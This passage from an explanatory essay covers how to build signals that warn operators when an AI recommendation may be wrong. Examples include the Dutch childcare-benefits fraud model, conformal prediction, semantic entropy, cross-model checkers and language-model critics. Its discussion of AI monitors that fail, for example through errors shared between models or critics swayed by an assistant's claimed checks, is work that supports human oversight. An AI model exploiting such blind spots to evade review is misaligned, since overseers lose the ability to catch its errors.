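
**Address and tax records.** Shortly before the agency introduced the model, criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home. An applicant who has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years does not fit this scheme, so the records are a rebutting defeater. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp worry that officials might approve any application with a sound address, and suggest further human review instead of immediate approval. A more basic problem is that the records are evidence against organised fraud, whereas the model estimated the risk of any mistake, deliberate or not, such as a long-time taxpayer entering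 the wrong number of childcare hours.

After the fraud became public, the fraudsters moved to other regions and changed their methods. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest adding a note whenever Bulgarian nationality weighed heavily in a score. The note would warn the official that the old pattern might no longer hold. The model could not have triggered such a note, because it recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch.

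They similarly suggest that if fraudsters used to name a childcare provider close to home and later switched to distant ones, a nearby provider would become evidence of honesty. They acknowledge that they could not verify this pattern, and the ministry describes the opposite, with long distances associated with more mistakes and raising the score. A nearby provider therefore already counted in the applicant's favour.

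Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expected a counterfactual check to expose the influence of dual nationality. It would have found none, because the model treated everyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they held. The agency kept records of second nationalities, though. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for keeping these records and, as a separate violation, for using nationality in the model. A check that switched applicants between "Dutch" and "not Dutch" would have found an influence, because "not Dutch" raised the score until the agency dropped the indicator in October 2018.

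Even the right check would have missed some of the people affected. Suppose that in one month the agency has enough staff to review every application that scores above 0.80. One applicant scores 0.83 as a non-Dutch citizen and would score 0.77 as a Dutch citizen, so the check shows that nationality decided the selection. Another scores 0.95 and would score 0.91 as a Dutch citizen. Nationality raised this score too, but the check would not flag it because the application is selected either way. Reporting the change in the score would be more informative than reporting only whether the selection changed.

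**Documents from the applicant.** The fourth proposal is to let applicants answer the suspicion, for example with confirmation from the childcare provider or proof of address. To help them, the agency would say which factors had weighed most. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could not establish exactly what information the model used, because the agency had not published all the indicators. They therefore could not tell which documents would have added something new. (They were also unable to confirm that the data contained unusual cases, though they think it likely.)

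Officials did ask parents for documents, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The ministry acknowledges that the agency wrongly reduced or refused the benefit when parents sent nothing or when the agency failed to record what they sent. Some evidence was lost, and missing paperwork counted against the applicant.

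Evidence from the person affected can work as a defeater only if the organisation tells people what the doubt is, keeps what they send and does not treat silence as an admission. The organisation also has to consider who can respond, because applicants who have little money or time, or who speak little Dutch, are the least able to assemble a file. The scandal hit low-income and immigrant families hardest.

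The agency's planned replacement removed one of these obstacles. It used fixed rules based on experience. One rule, for example, selected applications in which the rent changed three times in quick succession, since the applicant may not know what to enter. The official knew which rule had selected the application and told the applicant, who could answer a specific doubt much more easily than an unexplained label. In September 2021 the agency decided to try the approach on 500 rent benefit applications, and it was still evaluating the trial when the state secretary wrote to parliament that November.

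### Is evidence of bias evidence of error?

Information about bias is a defeater only if it makes the recommendation less likely to be right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that the objection to bias is moral and that a biased output is not necessarily wrong. But they argue that attributes such as nationality or gender usually have no causal role in what the system predicts, so a system that relies on them is probably using accidental patterns in its data and is plausibly less accurate.

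The Dutch case supports this only in part. Staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the agency used only indicators that had predictive value. Nationality can predict mistakes without causing them, because it can stand in for unfamiliarity with the language or the rules. In the early years, the indicator may have made the scores more accurate on average while being unfair to careful non-Dutch applicants.

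The indicator's weight shrank as the agency added examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The original examples may have made these parents look worse than they were. If so, the bias was a sign of error from the start. Alternatively, better guidance, some of it in other languages, may have reduced their mistakes. If so, the model had been right about the group but had gone out of date.

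The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a clearer link between bias and error. Whether a foreign parent qualifies for the benefit depends partly on lawful residence. Citizens of EU countries and a few others must be registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners need a valid residence permit. The model did not use registration or permit status, so it raised foreigners' scores whether or not they met the residence conditions. The regulator concluded that an indicator based on lawful residence would have predicted entitlement more accurately. A valid permit would have been a good rebutting defeater for doubts about residence, though not for doubts about income or hours.

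A designer who finds that nationality changes the output should repair the system, even if that makes it less accurate. The regulator found the indicator discriminatory because it lacked an objective justification. Showing the finding to officials case by case would leave them to decide whether to follow recommendations that the agency had no right to produce. Testing whether nationality changes the output is more useful to developers before release and to auditors afterwards. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the machine-learning model behind Rotterdam's welfare risk scores. Its experiment on the model showed that the system systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

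Testing nationality alone can also be falsely reassuring, because other indicators may stand in for it. Parents who were not Dutch, lived in cities, had family incomes below €20,000 or had no partner were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The state secretary thought this partly reflected who receives the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. A check that changes only nationality would miss any bias that works through income, city or family situation.

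### What the method misses

Failure analysis finds only the failures that someone thinks of. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp studied a scandal that official bodies had already investigated, yet some of their defeaters addressed mechanisms the model did not have. A designer working before release knows more about how the system works but less about how it will fail.

The five types also leave out at least one failure that may have mattered in this case, wrong examples in the training data. The agency retrained the model on applications that officials had checked, including those the model had selected. If an official wrongly marked an application as incorrect because the agency had lost the documents, the model could have learned from the mistake. None of the defeaters that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose would have revealed this, but rechecking a sample of officials' decisions might have.

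Reviewing a random sample of applications and comparing the results with the model's scores can reveal failures that nobody has imagined. It also reveals mistakes in applications that the model scored as safe, which no defeater would catch because nobody otherwise reviews them. The agency did have officials review some randomly chosen applications, which it used to retrain the model. The ministry admits that the agency evaluated the model's technical performance, handling and financial yield, but reflected too little on its purpose and overall output until late 2019.

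Sometimes the output is right and the harm comes from the action taken on it. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be a real mistake, and the model would have been right to flag the application. According to Amnesty International, that mistake was enough for the agency to reclaim all the benefit it had already paid and stop future payments. Evidence against the recommendation could not have helped these parents, who needed a different rule. This is why the first step is to ask what happens when the operator accepts the recommendation.

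Genuine contrary evidence can also mislead if the system has already taken it into account. Suppose 2% of applications are fraudulent, and the system labels 60% of these and 6% of the honest ones. A labelled application then has a 17% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose a long tax record is three times as common among honest applicants as among fraudsters. If the record is independent of everything the label is based on, it lowers the chance to about 6%. If the system already took full account of the record and applied the label anyway, the chance is still 17%. An official who sees the record listed as a defeater may count it twice and let through applications that should be checked.

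Buijsman and Veluwenkamp raise this problem for the address and tax records. They would show such evidence only if it is independent of the system and strongly indicates a particular answer. Independence is difficult to judge from outside. For example, the childcare model used the number of people registered at the applicant's address, so it already contained part of what an address check would show. Developers can usually check this by looking at the list of inputs, but if a model reads whole documents or images, they may not know what information it used. It is then safer to show the fact with a note that the system may already have used it.

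Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also mention the reverse of a defeater, a notice that the checks found nothing wrong. It could save operators time, but it is only as reliable as the list of failures being checked for. If the childcare officials had seen "no problems found" after a check for dual nationality, the notice would have been accurate, and it would have made a model that penalised foreigners look fair. A notice that lists the checks, such as "address confirmed, input similar to past cases", at least lets the operator see what was not checked.

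## Building signals that a recommendation may be wrong

Once designers know how a system is likely to fail, they need a way to check for signs of failure in the case an operator is handling. Software usually has to do this because the operator rarely has time. When the software finds a sign of failure, it shows the operator a flag. A flag on a correct recommendation is a false flag.

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The worth of any signal depends on how often it appears on the 50 wrong recommendations and how often on the 950 right ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

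odds of error after the signal = odds of error before × P(signal | wrong) / P(signal | right)

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the chance of error is 5%. A signal that appears on 40 of the wrong recommendations (80%) and 95 of the right ones (10%) is 8 times as common on the wrong ones, so seeing it raises the chance of error to about 30%. A signal that is equally common on both doesn't change the chance of error, however alarming it looks.

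### The system's own confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence that many systems already report. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often recommendations are right, so that 70% of those made with 70% confidence are right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, simulated a calibrated assistant by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% and then making the answer right with that probability. Their overconfident assistant also displayed a confidence but was right less often than it implied.

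Developers of a real system have to measure calibration. They run the system on past cases with known answers, sort these into groups b by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in the group and N is the total. Developers can then fit a correction that raises or lowers the displayed figures. Calibration alone does not produce defeaters. A system that reports 95% confidence on all 1,000 cases in the example is perfectly calibrated, but operators cannot tell from its confidence which 50 are wrong.

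Conformal prediction turns confidence into a set of answers that the system cannot rule out. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Take n past cases with known answers that the system did not learn from.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the designer will accept. Call this score q.
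4. For a new case, show every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 past cases and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest score. If q is 0.80, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%. When three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the set contains the first two, and the second gives the operator a reason to doubt the first. As long as new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, the sets contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average.

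The choice of α is easy to get wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time can meet a 95% target by always naming one answer, so the method may flag almost nothing. At a 99% target, only about 10 sets in 1,000 may omit the right answer, so at least about 40 of the system's 50 errors must appear in sets that contain both the wrong recommendation and the right answer. But the guarantee doesn't limit false flags, and a weak system may meet the target by showing two answers in most cases.

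The guarantee also holds only on average. Sets that contain the true answer for 97% of 900 common cases and 77% of 100 rare ones still reach 95% overall. If conditions change after step 1, even the average may fall short.

### Asking a language model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The simplest check is to ask the question K times and compute the share of samples that give the most common answer. For free text, software first groups the answers by meaning and then computes the semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. With natural logarithms, ten samples that split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, while ten that agree have an entropy of 0.

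Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples well, but it detects errors the model repeats every time poorly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question from four language models and separated the two kinds of error. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. Some scores fall below 0.5 because a repeated error looks more certain than many right answers. Scores based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words were only slightly better on repeated errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

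Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, the largest size gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of these steady answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 48% over all questions and only 52% on those with steady answers. These figures imply that the unsteady answers were wrong about two times in three but accounted for fewer than a third of all errors.

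Three Claude models showed a similar pattern in a small follow-up with 48 questions. Answers that stayed the same across repeated samples were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7, the largest model, and 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. Ding also asked a smaller GPT-4.1 model to rate its own confidence, and separately measured the probability it gave to its answer being true. Neither signal tracked correctness better than repeated sampling, and combining all three ranked the answers no better than sampling alone. This fits the idea that signals from one model miss the same errors.

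Some answers that stay the same across repeated samples depend on irrelevant details. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the largest GPT-4.1 model kept the same majority answer on only 56% of the questions. Designers can vary the order or wording between samples to expose such answers, although Ding did not measure how many more errors this would catch.

### Inputs unlike the training data

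Distance methods examine the input and ignore the answer. The developers represent each training case as a list of numbers x and record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance of the training data, so it picks up unusual combinations of features. In a benefits office, an applicant aged 20 is ordinary and so is an applicant with four children, but a 20-year-old with four children is rare. The distance to the k-th nearest training case works better when the training data form several separate clusters. With either measure, the developers compute the distances for some ordinary cases held back from training, and flag new cases that lie beyond, say, the 99th percentile of those distances.

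By design, this check flags about 1% of ordinary cases, whether or not the system gets them wrong. It misses errors on typical-looking cases, including errors caused by wrong examples in the training data. It also cannot detect a missing feature, such as the residence permits that the Dutch childcare model did not use.

Designers who buy access to a language model usually can't inspect its training data. They can instead measure how far a new case is from the cases in their own log of checked cases. A flag then means only that the organisation has little record of how the system performs on cases like this one.

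### A second system

The signals described so far use one system's output or training data, so they tend to miss errors that don't appear unusual in either. The standard remedy is to train an ensemble of models on different samples of the data and run all of them on each case. The disagreement score is 1 minus the share of models that give the most common answer, so a 7-to-3 split scores 0.3.

With language models there is a cheaper version that needs only one extra reading of the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the first model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable the second model finds it:

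CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p₂(word t | question, earlier words))

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p₂ is the second model's probability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this "cross-model perplexity" had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

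A second system can catch the main system's errors only where it doesn't make the same ones. In the earlier example, the main system made 50 errors in 1,000 yes/no cases. Suppose a checker errs on 100 of those cases. If its errors are independent, it is wrong 10% of the time whether the main system is right or wrong. It then repeats 5 of the 50 errors and disagrees on the other 45. It also errs on 95 of the 950 cases that the main system got right, which produces 95 false flags. If the checker instead repeats half of the main system's errors, disagreement catches 25 and raises 75 false flags.

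| Main system's errors that the checker repeats | Errors caught | False flags | Errors left where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 (independent) | 45 | 95 | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| 25 of 50 | 25 | 75 | 25 of 900 (2.8%) |
| 50 of 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 of 950 (5.3%) |

If the checker repeats all of the recommending system's errors, every flag is false, and a recommendation that the checker confirms is slightly more likely to be wrong than an unchecked one. Even a modest overlap does damage, since repeating half of the errors corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two systems' mistakes.

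*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) comes close to a real version of this table. It compares three language models that decided whether about 1,000 short answers reached a score of 3.0. GPT got 154 wrong. If the other two models' errors had been independent, both would have repeated only about four of GPT's errors, but they repeated 89. Flagging every case in which the three disagreed would have produced 155 flags, 65 on GPT's errors and 90 false.

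Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the errors that no disagreement check can catch, because every model gives the same wrong answer. For two equally accurate models it reduces to

shared errors = s² × [(1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a)]

where a is accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, and s is the chance that a model in error picks the most tempting wrong answer. In a yes/no task s is 1. Two models that are each right 95% of the time then share 2.5 errors per 1,000 cases if ρ is 0, and about 17 if ρ is 0.3. Liu measured this floor for panels of models from different companies. It was zero on 60 competition mathematics problems, where wrong answers scatter, 3% on GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge.

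### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading the checker may therefore reduce false flags but make its remaining errors coincide more often with the main system's.

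Later measurements in specialised fields are at least as high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the same benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a dissenting model had the correct answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong. But an operator who saw the dissent would not have known which model to believe.

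*ClinEdge* (2026) tests seven medical AI systems on real patient cases chosen for their difficulty. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option, and six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. The systems' errors probably overlap less on everyday cases, but hard cases are where a hospital would most want a second opinion.

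Confident errors also overlap heavily. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that another model had gotten wrong with high confidence, and each repeated 80 or 81 of the errors. One possible reason is that all the models read the same written criteria. When the text clearly pointed to one answer and the human label differed, every model followed the text. Even quite different models can thus make the same errors because their inputs are the same. Similarly, the officers on the Vincennes who repeated the F-14 label added no evidence, because they all got it from one operator.

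However, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one error in every sample. The questions called for free-text answers, which allow many more ways to be wrong than a list of options does. Designers may therefore get more out of a checker that writes its own answer before seeing the recommendation. This helps little with yes/no recommendations, because two wrong systems must give the same answer.

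Choosing a checker from another company is no guarantee of different errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the times at least one was wrong. They then corrected for chance, using the wrong answers that other models tended to choose:

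κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means that two models share no more errors than chance would produce. The study also estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their responses together. Mean κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not help predict shared errors. The study did not test whether choosing a dissimilar checker improves decisions. A more direct approach is to run candidate checkers on the main system's known errors and count how many each one repeats.

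*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs checking, while agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. In its example, a faulty piece of translated code had already passed the checks, and the developers found the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and it behaved differently.

### Records, sensors and tests

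The best source of independent errors is one that does not use the same input as the recommendation, such as a register, a laboratory result or a second sensor. The designer works out what must be true if the recommendation is right and checks it against that source. Suppose a register holds the relevant fact for 30 of the 50 errors, and is out of date or matched to the wrong person in 2% of the 950 correct cases. The check catches 30 errors and raises 19 false flags. It finds fewer errors than the independent checker in the table, but three in five of its flags are correct, compared with one in three for that checker.

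The software must distinguish "the record contradicts the recommendation" from "no record found". On the Vincennes, the crew failed to find the airliner in the flight schedule, which seemed to confirm its label as hostile, and they shot it down. Software can also miss a record because of a misspelt name or a wrong time zone.

The record must also be one the system has not already used, because two systems that read the same faulty sensor will make the same error. Records can be wrong too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used tests to decide whether code was correct. While studying AI-written objections, they found that some tests in one collection did not match the written specification.

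Running a test on code serves the same purpose as looking up a record. Many recommendations can't be checked in either way, so designers use arguments instead.

### Objections written on demand

A language model can argue against any answer. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for an AI devil's advocate, including ones that ask for competing explanations or for a small change in the input that would reverse the result. The paper does not test whether the prompts work.

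A model instructed to object will do so whether the answer is right or wrong. P(objection | wrong) and P(objection | right) are both 1, so the existence of an objection carries no information. An objection becomes a signal only if the model is allowed to agree and objects more often, or with stronger arguments, when the answer is wrong.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a written requirement with either a correct or a faulty program. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rejected 98% of the faulty programs in one collection but also 26% of the correct ones. When the researchers also asked it to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected every faulty program and 73% of the correct ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, started from the same figures, but with the longer prompt it rejected only 36% of the correct programs. A designer who wanted a written defeater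 would also ask for an explanation, and here that made the objections less informative.

Some valid objections to a recommendation's reasoning barely change the odds that the recommendation is wrong. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic examined solutions to geometry problems without knowing which had reached the right answer. It rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers and 181 of the 195 with right ones. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on the right-answer solutions and agreed with every one, so the reasoning was faulty. Similarly, in a *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the right treatment but three had misread the image. Such objections are still a good reason to distrust the explanation.

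The table applies these rates to the 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors. About half of the programs and geometry solutions were wrong, so the raw share of objections that were correct would not carry over to a setting with few errors, but the ratio does.

| Critic | Objects when wrong | Objects when right | Ratio | False flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | 98% | 26% | 3.7 | 249 |
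| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and fix (Jin and Chen) | 99% | 36% | 2.8 | 342 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix (Jin and Chen) | 100% | 73% | 1.4 | 695 |
| Geometry critic | 100% | 93% | 1.1 | 882 |

Critics differ in how often they raise false alarms. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B called seven defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet five, o1-preview one and o3-mini none, though with so few queries the differences were not statistically significant. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics looked for wrong labels in image collections and other data, and false alarms amounted to 5–15% of each collection. Using a different model as the critic reduced false alarms slightly, from 2,805 to 2,692 on 50,000 small photographs.

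Elasky and colleagues had better results on programming tasks and logic puzzles. Their critic agreed or disagreed with a stronger model's answer, and a weaker model then judged that answer. In three of the five pairings, the critic's comments reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object, especially on the puzzles. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its comments didn't help. One objection was as useful as a longer exchange. Because the judges were models, the results show only that the objections contained usable information.

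A designer can raise the ratio by requiring checkable evidence for each objection. In nearly half of the unfounded rejections in Jin and Chen's study, the critic claimed a general flaw in the logic, often without an example to prove it, and in another 14% it invented a requirement. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) accepts a critique only with a "witness" that a verifier can confirm within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original program and the critic's proposed fix, so that the software can discard an objection if the fix changes nothing that matters.

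In one transcript from Elasky and colleagues, the critic drafted two objections to a puzzle solution, could not name any square that should have been different, and withdrew both. It had not worked out the puzzle's rule either, so its agreement was only weak evidence that the solution was right. Any filter that discards objections nobody can confirm removes many false flags, but it also removes sound objections whose evidence is hard to produce. The operator cannot tell a recommendation that survived a thorough check from one that the critic could not assess.

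## Setting the threshold for showing a defeater

Most of these signals vary in strength. Two systems can disagree slightly or completely, and an input can be a little or very unlike the training data, so a designer has to decide how strong a signal must be before the operator sees a flag. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp left this question open. They expected the threshold to vary with the stakes, since people want more certainty before ordering a missile strike than before rejecting a job candidate, and thought statistical frameworks might help with the trade-off. A usable rule has to cover how much the defeater should lower confidence in the recommendation and what happens when an operator acts on the doubt.

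### How far a defeater should lower confidence

Kotzen's definitions of rebutting and undercutting fit into one equation, again with H for the claim, E for the system's output and D for the defeater:

odds(H | E and D) = odds(H) × [p(D | H) / p(D | not H)] × [p(E | H and D) / p(E | not H and D)]

A rebutting defeater makes the first bracket smaller than 1. An undercutting defeater reduces the second bracket, which is the strength of the output for someone who already knows the defeater. Kotzen uses the term "hybrid" for a defeater that does both. An example is the news that a fraud label was based on a mistyped address and that the applicant's real address matches the tax records.

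Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or civilian, and a system labels 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of civilian aircraft as hostile. The label is then 19 times as common on hostile aircraft, so it raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 1:1 to 19:1, which is 95% confidence.

The crew now learns that the equipment was picking up replies from a nearby airfield, so the label would have appeared whatever the aircraft was. This undercutting defeater reduces the ratio from 19 to 1, and confidence returns to 50%. If the crew instead finds that the aircraft matches a scheduled flight, and such matches are 20 times as common among civilian aircraft, the odds become 19 × 1/20 = 0.95. Confidence falls to about 49%. (This assumes that the match and the label are independent.)

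The numbers are almost the same, but the operator should do different things next. After the undercutting defeater, the crew has no useful evidence about the aircraft and should correct the setting and query it again. After the rebutting defeater, the crew has two strong pieces of conflicting evidence, at least one of them misleading. Another query might only repeat the original error, so it makes more sense to check that the schedule entry is for the right day and time zone. If there is no time for either check, the two cases can be treated alike, and the decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

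The difference also matters when developers improve the system, because a rebutting defeater from the same old register then loses force. If the label appeared on only 0.5% of civilian aircraft, its ratio would be 190. The schedule match would then leave confidence at 90%, while the news about the airfield replies would still reduce it to 50%.

### Hit rates, false alarms and precision

A threshold applies to many cases, so a designer also has to count how many flags fall on right and wrong recommendations. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that get a flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that get one. Precision is the share of flags that fall on wrong recommendations. The table compares two settings of a signal for the earlier invented system, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations.

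| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right recommendations flagged | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 30% | 61% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a signal distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones and how much evidence it takes to trigger a flag:

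d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A higher d′ means a better signal. A higher c means that the signal must be stronger before a flag appears. Moving the threshold changes c, but only better evidence raises d′. (The small gap in d′ between the two settings is there because the theory assumes normal curves, which the invented figures follow only roughly.)

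A designer can change c by accident when a language model supplies the signal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, though the task was made easier by reviews that always exposed the error. But as the claimed checks grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. On 950 correct recommendations, that would be about 360 extra false flags. The rate barely changed for two Claude models. Designers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again whenever they change what the checking model reads.

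Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the system is wrong. If the system made only 5 errors in 1,000, the loose setting would flag 4 of them and about 100 right answers, for a precision of 4%. The strict setting would reach 13%. Precision is lower because there are fewer errors to find, although the signal is as good as before. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because the danger is usually so rare.

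Computer security is an extreme case. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If a second check caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, about one in 250 of its flags would be right.

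Laboratory figures can hide the low precision that comes with rare errors, because experimenters usually make errors common. In a mine-detection study, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), half of the sonar images contained a mine. The automated aid had the same d′ at both settings, and its precision was 87% at one and 79% at the other. If only one image in 100 had contained a mine, its precision would have been about 6% and 4%, respectively.

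### What the extra flags gain

The better setting depends on both precision and what operators do with the flags. Suppose they correct 70% of flagged errors, wrongly overturn 5% of flagged right answers, and spend three minutes on each flag.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 28 | 21 |
| Right answers overturned | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Net corrections | 23.25 | 20.05 |
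| Operator time | 6.75 hours | 2.45 hours |

The loose setting produces about 3 more net corrections but takes 4.3 more hours of work, or roughly 80 minutes per additional correction. That extra work could be worthwhile in a cancer clinic and wasteful in an office that checks expense claims.

A looser setting should be judged by whether its added flags justify the added burden. Loosening the setting adds 86 flags, and only 10 of them fall on errors. The added flags have a precision of 12%, compared with 30% for the loose setting as a whole. A designer who looks only at the overall figure will therefore greatly overestimate the precision of the added flags.

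### A rule for showing a flag

The same reasoning works for a single flag. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, given the signal. Let r be the chance that a flag leads the operator to correct a real error, and w the chance that it leads the operator to overturn a right answer. B is the benefit of a correction, L is the harm of a wrong reversal and T is the cost of the operator's time. The flag is worth showing if

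p × r × B > (1 − p) × w × L + T

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (wL + T) / (rB + wL)

Both r and w include only changes that the flag causes. If operators catch 20% of errors without a flag and 70% with one, r is 50%.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a framework for security alerts, uses the textbook version of this rule, a threshold of C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. The two formulas agree if a false flag costs wL + T and a missing flag costs rB − T. The longer formula is more useful here because a flag doesn't correct anything itself, and because a designer can measure or change each of the formula's terms.

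The table gives the threshold for different stakes, with r, w and the three minutes as before. Benefits and harms are in minutes of operator time.

| Benefit of correcting an error | Harm of a wrong reversal | Show the flag if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 13% |
| 600 minutes | 600 minutes | 7% |
| 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.4% |
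| 60 minutes | 600 minutes | 46% |

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below w / (r + w), which is 6.7% here. Below that, flags cause more wrong reversals than corrections. If the designer put a flag on all 1,000 recommendations, operators would correct 35 errors and overturn about 48 right answers.

Unequal stakes have a much larger effect. An unnecessary second look at a scan may take an hour, while a missed tumour does far more harm, so even weak evidence against "no tumour" deserves a flag. On a warship under attack, wrongly rejecting the label "hostile" could result in the loss of the ship, and wrongly accepting it could kill the passengers of an airliner. The rule doesn't supply these values, so the designer has to state them to use it.

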